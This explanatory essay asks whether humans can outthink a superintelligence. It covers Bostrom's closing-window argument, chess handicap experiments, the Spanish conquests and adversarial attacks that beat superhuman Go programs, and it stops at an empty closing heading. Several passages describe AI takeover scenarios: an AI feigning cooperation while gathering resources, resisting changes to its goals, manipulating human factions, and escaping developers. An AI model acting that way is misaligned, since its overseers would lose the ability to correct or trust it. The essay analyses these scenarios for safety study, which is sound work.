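# Can Humans Still Outthink a Superintelligence, and Is Time Running Out?

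## What the question is and how the argument runs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, most likely a computer, that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued about what would happen to people if one existed. Part of this argument is about whether humans have any strategic advantage over such a machine, what that advantage is, and whether it is running out as AI improves.

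The worry goes back to the early years of computing. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control, as Prospect magazine recounts. The best-known version of the worry is a comparison in *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends mostly on what people do, because people have cleverer brains. Machines that surpassed people in general intelligence could put people in the same position. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this "the gorilla problem", according to an NZ Herald article on his book *Human Compatible*.

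In Bostrom's account, a modest lead in intelligence let humans develop language, technology and complex societies. Each generation built on the work of the one before, so a small difference in brains grew into a very large difference in power. The comparison with gorillas fails in one respect, because gorillas played no part in making humans, while people will build the first superintelligence, or at least the system that turns into it. Bostrom counts this as the one advantage humans have, and the Oxford Martin School (2014), in its description of the book, says that humans get "to make the first move". He also thinks people will probably get only one try, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences.

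### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could be superintelligent. One is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, a simulated human brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

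A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing group or system across many general fields. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful than current human groups such as companies and governments. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with present-day communications and a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's rank, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

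A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It surpasses humans in intelligence by at least as much as humans surpass elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

MegaEarth assumes that more minds produce proportionally more insight, which isn't obvious. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, one reader pointed out that Europe had Newton when its population was under 200 million, and that far larger populations since have not produced thousands of Newtons. The same reader estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The estimate deserves little weight because it comes from a forum comment whose writer had not put the analysis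 online. But if adding minds adds little insight, a collective superintelligence is a less formidable opponent than the MegaEarth arithmetic suggests.

Bostrom thinks any of the three forms of superintelligence could, given time, build the other two, but they differ in what they can do directly. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that have to happen in order, and numbers help most with work that splits into parts. Higher-quality thinking might solve problems that no number of ordinary humans could solve together, and he suggests that these include some kinds of strategic thinking. If so, people could not make up the difference by assigning more planners.

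### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom uses a separate term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The nearest historical case he discusses is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and may have had, or been within reach of, a decisive military advantage. That advantage came from a weapon and did not require American planners to be cleverer than Soviet ones, so a side can have a decisive advantage without superior thinking.

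What counts as a decisive strategic advantage also depends on the era. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. Under that definition, humans would deny a machine the advantage if they had even one move it could not counter.

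Bostrom thinks that whoever controlled the first superintelligence would probably have such an advantage, and that a modest lead could be enough. Suppose projects need nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival had a system that did most of the work of improving itself.

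*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) disputes that a superintelligent AI would necessarily dominate, because other AIs that are only slightly less intelligent may be able to resist it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about the race between states, adds that to dominate, the system would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. How much intelligence it would take to overcome these obstacles is unknown, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this among its open research questions.

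### Strategically superhuman agents

General intelligence may be the wrong thing to watch if the concern is losing control. Bostrom remarks that if we knew an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do, and he prefers to list tasks that matter strategically. One is "strategizing", which covers planning, forecasting and setting priorities to reach distant goals against intelligent opposition. He can imagine a collective superintelligence that has enormous economic output but lacks this skill.

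Ben Weinstein-Raun builds a whole threshold around it in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He asks when humanity should count as having lost to AI agents, and proposes to watch for strategically superhuman agents: AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. At present, he writes, such action takes at least three skills:

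- modelling and predicting some broad part of the world accurately, above all individual people and groups of people;
- social skill, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building;
- robust planning and acquisition of resources over years, with the ability to adjust as circumstances change.

Among humans, these are the skills of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

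Weinstein-Raun prefers this threshold to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can, because people define AGI inconsistently and most definitions include abilities that have no bearing on who ends up in charge. For example, an AI that is bad at physically solving a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a human to solve one. Some of these irrelevant abilities might be harder for machines to acquire than strategic ones, in which case the danger would arrive before AGI, and AGI would be the wrong warning sign to watch for. He admits that his own threshold is still vague and claims only that it is closer to the problem.

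One reader objected that a small agent on a laptop, with bad goals, no enforced limits and hardly any money, would not mean that humanity had lost. Weinstein-Raun agreed, and said his definition already accounts for this because it concerns strategic action in an actual situation. An agent on a laptop qualifies only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups, and a perfect strategist inside a sealed simulation has no strategic power. The reader still doubted that even the best human strategists achieve much without large resources, but accepted that a system with better-than-human strategy and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

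The definition therefore combines reasoning with resources. This is useful for deciding when to worry, but it makes it harder to tell what reasoning alone contributes. The narrower term "thinking advantage" means being better than an opponent at predicting, planning and inventing, apart from any advantage in resources. The agent on the laptop could have a large thinking advantage and still be strategically weak.

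### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Humans can still outthink AI" could mean any of the following:

- Humans outthink today's AI systems.
- Humans could outthink a superintelligence once it exists.
- Humans can act before a superintelligence exists.

Evidence about current AI systems helps show whether humans can outthink AI today, but it shows very little beyond that. A list of the mistakes these systems make is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which by definition makes far fewer.

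The claim that humans can outthink an existing superintelligence nearly contradicts the definition of the word. There is some room for it because a superintelligence exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking, but not necessarily all, and because people might avoid defeat without thinking better. In *Superintelligent*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky requires that in every cognitive domain a superintelligence be either far better than all humans or at least optimal. He notes that it still could not win at tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, because a human can also play it perfectly. Bostrom is less hopeful about the real world. He assumes that a superintelligence would not adopt any plan so poor that present-day humans could foresee its failure, which rules out many stories in which people win.

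Humans don't have to outthink a superintelligence to act before it does. Its developers write the training procedure, decide whether to run it and choose what to connect the system to. This gives them an advantage even if the finished system could outplan them completely. Bostrom has this advantage in mind, so he can consistently hold that humans have the first move and that they would lose any contest that came after it. On his view, they still have to solve the design problem, which he thinks looks quite difficult.

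### The closing-window argument

If the first move is the human advantage, its value depends on how long it lasts. The closing-window argument says that humans can shape the outcome now, will lose that ability as AI improves, and so must act before then. In steps, it runs:

1. Humans have an edge over AI systems now, including the power to decide which systems to build and how.
2. Machine ability is growing much faster than human ability and will overtake it.
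3. Once humans lose the edge, they cannot regain it.
4. Remedies need lead time, the time from the start of work on a remedy until it works.
5. Therefore humans must act early, while they have the edge and enough time left for remedies to take effect.

Much of the material comes from Bostrom, but the idea that time is running out does not. He says outright that his case does not depend on a breakthrough being near, or on anyone being able to predict when one will come. Writers who want a date have to get it elsewhere, for instance from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or from an estimate of the point of no return, after which humans can no longer change the outcome.

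Premise 1 would be false if some AI system had already overtaken the best human groups at strategic action. It could also be false if companies and states were racing so hard that none of them could stop or change course. Humans might then still think better than every AI system but be unable to use that advantage.

For premise 2, Bostrom starts from the hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Faster parts do not by themselves make a better thinker, so he adds a simple model of improvement. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the effort going into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Let people supply a constant effort *c*, let the system eventually contribute effort equal to its own intelligence, and let recalcitrance fall as 1/*I*. Then:

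d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) / (1/*I*) = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

While people do nearly all the work, the *I* in the bracket is negligible and ability doubles at a steady pace, which Bostrom sets at every 18 months. Once the system contributes as much as the people, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months ability has grown a thousandfold. He offers this as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work, growth is only exponential. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way, which leaves *I* without a unit.

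Premise 2 would be false if machine progress levelled off before it reached superhuman strategy. Weinstein-Raun describes one way this could happen, though he finds it implausible: an AI that improved itself very quickly would have to learn about people with almost no live human interaction, which might not be enough. The premise would also fail if human ability kept pace. A reader of his essay suggested that it could, because people with better tools would keep raising the level an AI has to reach. Weinstein-Raun accepted this in principle but doubted it would help much, because AI systems could adopt most of the same improvements. He made an exception for changes to humans themselves, such as brain–computer interfaces.

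The case for premise 3 is that a superintelligence would defend its position. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book, reports his view that an AI will resist changes to its final goals once it is running. Russell, writing in Scientific American, rejected the idea that people could just switch such machines off, since the machines would think of that too. The premise would be false if a superintelligence lacked a decisive strategic advantage long enough for people to recover. This could happen if rival AIs held it in check, nuclear deterrence still worked, or others copied whatever had put it ahead. Copying has often been quick. In six strategic technology races of the twentieth century, including those for the fission bomb and the first satellite, Bostrom finds that the nearest follower was roughly one month to five years behind the leader.

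Bostrom opens his book with a fable that illustrates premise 4. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl chick and raise it as a helper. One sparrow says they should first learn how to tame owls. The elder replies that taming sounds very hard, so they should find an egg first, and the flock flies off to look for one. The premise would be false if taming were quick or could wait until the owl had hatched. Russell once thought there were "probably decades" to plan, which would allow even a slow remedy to start later.

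The fable also points to a gap between the premises and the conclusion. The two or three sparrows who stay behind to work on taming soon find it extremely difficult without an owl to practise on. If the same is true of remedies for superintelligence, starting early may achieve little, and most of the useful work would happen in a short period near the end, when the systems are advanced enough to study but still weak enough to control. The argument also depends on the assumption that losing the edge would be bad. Weinstein-Raun allows for an AI whose goals are compatible with human interests, in which case people could be thoroughly outmatched without having lost.

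## What being outthought means, and how much a thinking advantage buys

The closing-window argument rests on the premise that humans will lose control once they lose their edge in thinking. Whether they would depends on the kind of contest. The best chess programs beat even the best human players, but anyone who knows the right moves in tic-tac-toe can draw against any opponent. A conflict with a superintelligence would fall somewhere between those cases, and much of the disagreement about the danger is about where it would fall.

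### Knowing who will win but not how

A chess player facing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, cannot predict its moves but can still be very confident of losing. Anyone who could predict its moves would play at least as well as Deep Blue just by making them, as *Vinge's Principle* points out on Arbital, a former reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas about AI.

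As a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move but more sure of the result. *Vingean uncertainty*, a reference entry on LessWrong, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write about a mind greater than a human's, and his editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

The entry uses an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, to show that these beliefs are consistent. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. On any single turn you assign the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but you expect a far easier game against RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one picked by chance, while a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably better than the one you thought was best.

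*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by titotal, reports that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thinks there is no point going into the details of such a fight. He has a point, because failing to imagine how a superintelligence would win is poor evidence that it couldn't. But people are confident about Deep Blue because they have seen it play, under fixed rules and from an equal start. Nobody has a record like that for a superintelligence acting in the world, so confidence that it would win has to come from the definition of "superintelligence" or from an argument about how much thinking matters in the world.

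Proponents also accept that the idea has limits. *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for very simple, closed domains, which would include tic-tac-toe. A system can also be unpredictable in one domain and predictable outside it. Yudkowsky (2015) writes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Developers who keep an AI system behind strict limits hope for something similar. They have much less reason to hope for it if the system's domain includes persuading the people who maintain the limits.

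### Efficiency

A stricter idea is efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. The definition has separate parts for beliefs and plans:

- Epistemic efficiency: you cannot predict which way the agent's estimates will be wrong.
- Instrumental efficiency: the agent's strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of.

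An efficient agent can still be wrong. A superintelligence might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you shouldn't expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high. If you could work that out, it could use the same method to correct its estimate. The stock market is the closest familiar case. Share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which large companies' shares will move by 10% over the next month.

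Whether an agent is efficient depends on who is judging its choices. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player, so if its move looks like a mistake, the player has misunderstood the position. Arbital's entry does not claim that the program is efficient relative to everyone, because a strong grandmaster with hours to think might occasionally find a better move. Companies are much less efficient. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, which suggests that outsiders had recognized that keeping the executive was a mistake long before the board acted.

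Bostrom comes close to assuming instrumental efficiency when he says that a superintelligence would not adopt a plan whose failure people could foresee. But efficiency means choosing well among the available options, which may all be bad. A perfect chess player with only a king left will lose to a competent amateur, even though nobody could suggest a better move.

A reader who commented on the entry doubted that much depends on efficiency. The reader argued that AI systems will probably be smarter than people in some ways and not in others, and that the safety problem doesn't fundamentally change when they become smarter in every way. Someone conceded in reply that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do. An AI could be dangerous long before it was efficient, but a system that usually beats people might have flaws they can find and exploit, as some of the best Go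 programs did.

### Measuring a gap in skill

Chess has a standard way to put a number on being better. An Elo rating measures playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. If the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76 points per game. The expected score rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, at 400 points and 1/1.01, or about 0.99, at 800. Each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

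titotal gives a rating of 3549 for Stockfish 14, one of the strongest engines, and 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. On those figures Carlsen would score about one point in every 56 games. Both numbers are a few years old, though Carlsen still led the world rankings in September 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Кошмарный слон*.

The comparison is rough because the two ratings come from separate pools, and engines mostly play other engines. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating in a pool would leave its predictions unchanged. A rating is therefore meaningful only relative to others in the same pool. *Leela Chess Zero traps Stockfish in the King's Indian Defense, Simagin variation* gives Stockfish 3639 in one season of an engine championship, 90 points above titotal's figure. Ratings differ even more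 between human pools. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) converts the same set of results by one program into a performance rating of 2582, 2614, 2860 or 3036, depending on which human pool supplies the opponents' ratings.

Direct matches avoid the problem, but they are rare. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes one in which grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine. That is one point in eleven, exactly what the formula predicts for a rating gap of 400. The engine ran on a single graphics card and has become much stronger since.

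The formula is also least reliable at very large rating gaps, where few games exist to check it. It gives titotal, who is rated about 1100, a one in 1.3 million chance against Stockfish. Titotal expects the true chance to be lower and to depend mainly on stumbling on a bug in the program. Big upsets happen between humans. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) covers a young Thai player's win over Andrey Esipenko, an elite grandmaster. The formula gives a player rated 1858 an expected score of 0.8% against an opponent rated 2700. One such game is weak evidence about the formula, because the thousands of mismatches won by the stronger player go unreported.

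Smaller upsets are fairly common. In April 2026 Harika Dronavalli, rated 2470, beat Awonder Liang, rated 2718, as The Bridge reported in *Harika Dronavalli stuns world No 24 Awonder Liang at Grenke Freestyle Open* (2026). The formula gives her an expected score of 0.19, though both ratings are for classical chess and this was a freestyle event.

Chess also limits what extra skill can achieve. The vast majority of games between top engines end in draws, as Hindustan Times notes in *Black is OK. White has a problem*, probably because perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. No opponent can beat a player who is good enough to hold the draw. Humans are nowhere near that level in chess, and it is unknown whether such a level exists for real-world strategy. In replies to *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the LessWrong version of titotal's essay, one reader argues that the world has so many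 possible states and actions that human strategists resemble a four-year-old playing a third game of chess. This is an intuition, and real-world strategy has no rating list that could test it.

### What extra resources are worth

People would start a conflict with a new AI system holding nearly all the world's factories, weapons and money, so it would be strange to assume equal material. Chess players traditionally study unequal starts by having the stronger player give "odds", which means beginning the game with a piece missing.

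titotal played Stockfish this way. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, the results were about even. With a rook missing, titotal lost around 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to get a win. A missing knight was not enough to win even once. The method was to avoid blunders and swap pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale of piece values, a queen's advantage begins as 39 points against 30, and after both sides lose their bishops and knights it is 27 against 18. The lead grows from 30% to 50% and the position gets simpler, which leaves the better thinker less to work with.

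According to titotal, this refutes the idea that a smart enough player can overcome any disadvantage. That idea would have made it "obvious" that Stockfish could win without its queen.

Many of the LessWrong replies objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Its developers tuned it for normal chess, and it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. When it is a queen down, it rates every move as losing, so it doesn't favor the moves most likely to confuse an amateur. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, explains the alternative using rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random makes you impossible to exploit but also keeps you from exploiting anyone else. A player who wants to win has to exploit the opponent's habits and accept some risk.

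Since then, volunteers have trained versions of Leela specifically for odds games, and these have done far better. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a knight-odds match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, summarised three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, in the forum post *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test in November 2025, in which members of a Jerusalem chess club played slow games for prize money.

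| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time per player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900–2463 | 90 min + 30 s a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen (opponent without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s a move | Lost 14–20 |
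| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (very fast) | Drew the match |

Xiong's result came from an open challenge with a $300 prize. Titled players eventually played more than 400 games at that speed, and he was the only one who came out ahead. At full queen odds in blitz, a human needs nearly the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even. *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black* describes how a group of club teammates, most of them rated 2200 or higher, laughed at the idea of losing to an engine without a queen and then lost game after game.

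So titotal's experiment greatly underestimates how much material a weaker player needs, but the principle holds because the human still wins with a large enough handicap. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in slow games, a human rated about 2400 would break even against Leela playing without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even against it playing without a knight. If Leela's rating at even material is around 3600, which is a guess across two rating pools, a rook makes up for roughly 1,200 points of skill. The human still has to play accurately. In Jerusalem, nobody with an engine-measured accuracy score below 97% beat Leela at rook odds, and some players who scored over 90% lost.

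Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks the value of a handicap depends heavily on who receives it. A knight handicap is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master and about 600 to a player rated around 1800. It is worth perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because children at that level constantly give pieces away. Humanity's lead in resources would likewise help only as far as people could use it competently against a superintelligence.

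More time to think also helps the weaker side. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters but only 2321 in the slow Jerusalem games. Leela moved at blitz speed in both, so the drop came from giving the humans more time. Chess players take turns, so the humans were guaranteed that time. In a real conflict, a fast machine would not have to wait, and one LessWrong reader suggests that it might make a thousand moves for each human move.

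titotal accepts that secrecy, betrayal and new technology would favour the smarter side outside chess, but thinks the human lead in resources could be enormous if people caught a rogue AI early. With the world's militaries against it, and its servers dependent on human electricity, cleverness might not help. This is the strongest part of the case, and it depends on "early". A chess engine has to start the game a queen down. An AI that was losing could pretend to cooperate, gather resources and wait for better odds, and as one of titotal's readers pointed out, catching it before then is itself a contest of intelligence.

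### Who gets to try again

With enough tries, even a small chance of winning each one makes at least one win likely. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The weaker side's expected score can stand in for *p*, though it overstates the chance of winning because part of the score comes from draws. At a gap of 800 points, *p* is about 1%, so a 50% chance of at least one win takes *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 tries. At a gap of 400 points, it takes about seven. At titotal's one in 1.3 million, it takes around 900,000.

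Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption. If there is a 1% chance that a trick always works and a 99% chance that it never does, sixty-nine attempts are no better than one. But learning between attempts can improve a player's odds. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and still won the challenge, and *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes eventually beating the program with a 250-year-old opening line. These players could study an opponent that was not studying them, but an adaptive opponent might fix each weakness after a single loss.

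In a conflict between people and an AI, only a side that can survive losing gets to try again. While developers still control a system, they can test it, find that it behaves badly, retrain it and test again. The AI may get only one serious attempt, because developers would probably shut down or change a system they caught trying to escape. A successful takeover would reverse these positions, and Bostrom's view that people get one try would then apply.

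But humans may face more than one AI. Developers keep building new systems and run many copies of each, and a failed attempt that nobody notices has no consequences for the machine. If each of 69 systems had an independent 1% chance of permanently taking control, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about one half. People would have to keep preventing takeovers, and use the failed attempts they caught to reduce each system's chance of success.

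### Conquest as a test case

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the usual example of a small force beating a much larger one in the real world. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. He took the Aztec capital two years later. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's men ambushed and captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa while an army of some 40,000 was stationed nearby. They collected an enormous ransom in gold, executed him and marched on his capital.

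In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant offered these conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. Others objected that the Spanish had a lot of help. Diseases to which the Spanish were immune killed many of their opponents, and many local rebels joined them, wrongly expecting to benefit from the victory.

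Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied several years later that an AGI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one side or secretly manipulates events, and somehow ends up in charge. So he thinks it is still fair to say that a few hundred men twice conquered empires of millions.

This is a good answer to the point about allies, and it exposes a weakness in the chess comparison. The people and weapons that make up humanity's advantage can change sides, unlike a chess player's extra rook. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* describes how the Spanish took advantage of internal conflicts to form alliances with local peoples.

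It does less to answer the point about disease. Smallpox swept through the Aztec capital in 1521, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits the disease as much as Spanish military resources and strategy for that year's victory. Defenders of the comparison point to Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period without help from disease. Critics answer that he mostly took trading ports, a much smaller achievement than conquering an empire.

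Even on Kokotajlo's reading, the conquests are weak evidence about the value of a thinking advantage. Spaniards, Aztecs and Incas had the same kind of brain. The invaders also had better weapons, horses, immunity and perhaps more experience of such campaigns, so nobody can tell how much cunning added. The conquests do show that a side can win without starting with most of the resources, which counts against any argument that humanity is safe because it owns nearly everything.

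They also involved people who had never faced such an opponent. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world. But he would be surprised if the world were still that unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. He also noted that war takes large investments in people and equipment, which makes AI look better suited to productive work.

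Other cases went the opposite way. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes the "Whiz Kids", the young quantitative analysts whom Robert McNamara brought into the US Defense Department under President Kennedy. They reasoned carefully about Vietnam, but the result was still a catastrophe, partly because they had no reliable way to measure progress. The analysts were human, so their failure does not show that a superintelligence would fail. But strategists in a war rarely get the kind of feedback that developers use to improve a chess engine, which can play millions of games that each end with a clear result.

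## How people have beaten superhuman Go programs

The best-documented case of a weak player beating a far stronger one through a hidden flaw comes from Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and programs have become much stronger since. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that almost always beats KataGo, the strongest publicly available engine at the time, even though it plays so badly that a human novice can beat it.

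### How the attack works

KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search that looks ahead through possible continuations. The more positions it examines per move, the better it plays. It learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their attacking program, which they call an adversary, in a different way:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays game after game against a frozen copy of KataGo, which never learns from the results.
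2. When the adversary looks ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It trains only on its own moves, so it learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. It begins against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to stronger versions and then to versions that search more.

The researchers could feed any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but the adversary could not access the network's weights. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

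The first adversary won through a technicality. It led KataGo to pass and end the game while a few stray enemy stones still cancelled most of KataGo's territory under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, it produced a completely different attack.

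The new attack takes most of a game. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary surrounds the ring while KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% until just before the capture, often until one move before. By then nothing can save the ring, and losing so many stones decides the game. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring as late as move 189, with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

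David Wu, who developed KataGo, suggested that networks like KataGo's struggle to judge whether a group that loops back on itself is safe. Such groups are very rare in normal games, so a program trained on its own games has few examples of them to learn from.

The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost, in each of which it still had a winning move. KataGo chose a losing move in all five, even after examining a billion positions for each.

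### Other programs and human players

The same adversary, without further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. By the retry calculation, it has an even chance of winning at least once in about 11 games against Leela Zero or 19 against ELF.

People did much better once they understood the idea. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a popular Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, although a human professional with that head start would beat practically any opponent. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs, and a post in the forum thread where lightvector, in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, discussed the flaw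 mentions a success by a mid-level amateur. (Lightvector is Wu's online name.)

Pelrine played unaided, but he had relied on a program built by Wang and colleagues to discover the flaw. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before their program did. The program's network had about one million parameters, compared with about 47 million for KataGo's. Training it took the equivalent of roughly 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

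### Attempts to repair the flaw

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to fix the flaw. In December 2022 he began starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with rings in them. Early on, he reported that the network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions close to the final capture. He thought it was probably still quite exploitable by anyone who set the trap further ahead.

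Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. Wu's training on ring positions cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%. But when the researchers trained the adversary further against the repaired program, its win rate rose to 92%, using by their estimate 8% as much compute as the defence. Their itemised figures for the two KataGo networks they attacked with rings are slightly higher, at 13% and 9%, because they include all the compute used for the attacker's earlier versions. The extra training alone took far less compute. For the May 2024 network, it took 293 processor-days, less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 used for KataGo itself.

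They also found a "gift attack" that doesn't use rings. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at a low search setting, but fewer when KataGo searched more.

For their own first defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each version learned to beat the attacks it had seen, but the final version still lost to the next attacker, which had used 26% as much computing. The final version was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the unprotected KataGo from which it had started.

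The other defence was a new network design. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small local patches, and perhaps it had trouble following a large ring all the way round. The researchers trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained adversary beat this program in 78% of games. Since changing the network didn't help, they suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays opponents with the same blind spots.

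| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 4,096 | 75% |
| Same | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| Same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

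The defences did make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues had already thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make KataGo impractical to exploit. But an amateur who knows about the ring attack can defend against it practically every time by capturing the small group inside the ring, and none of the repaired programs became that reliable.

### What has happened since

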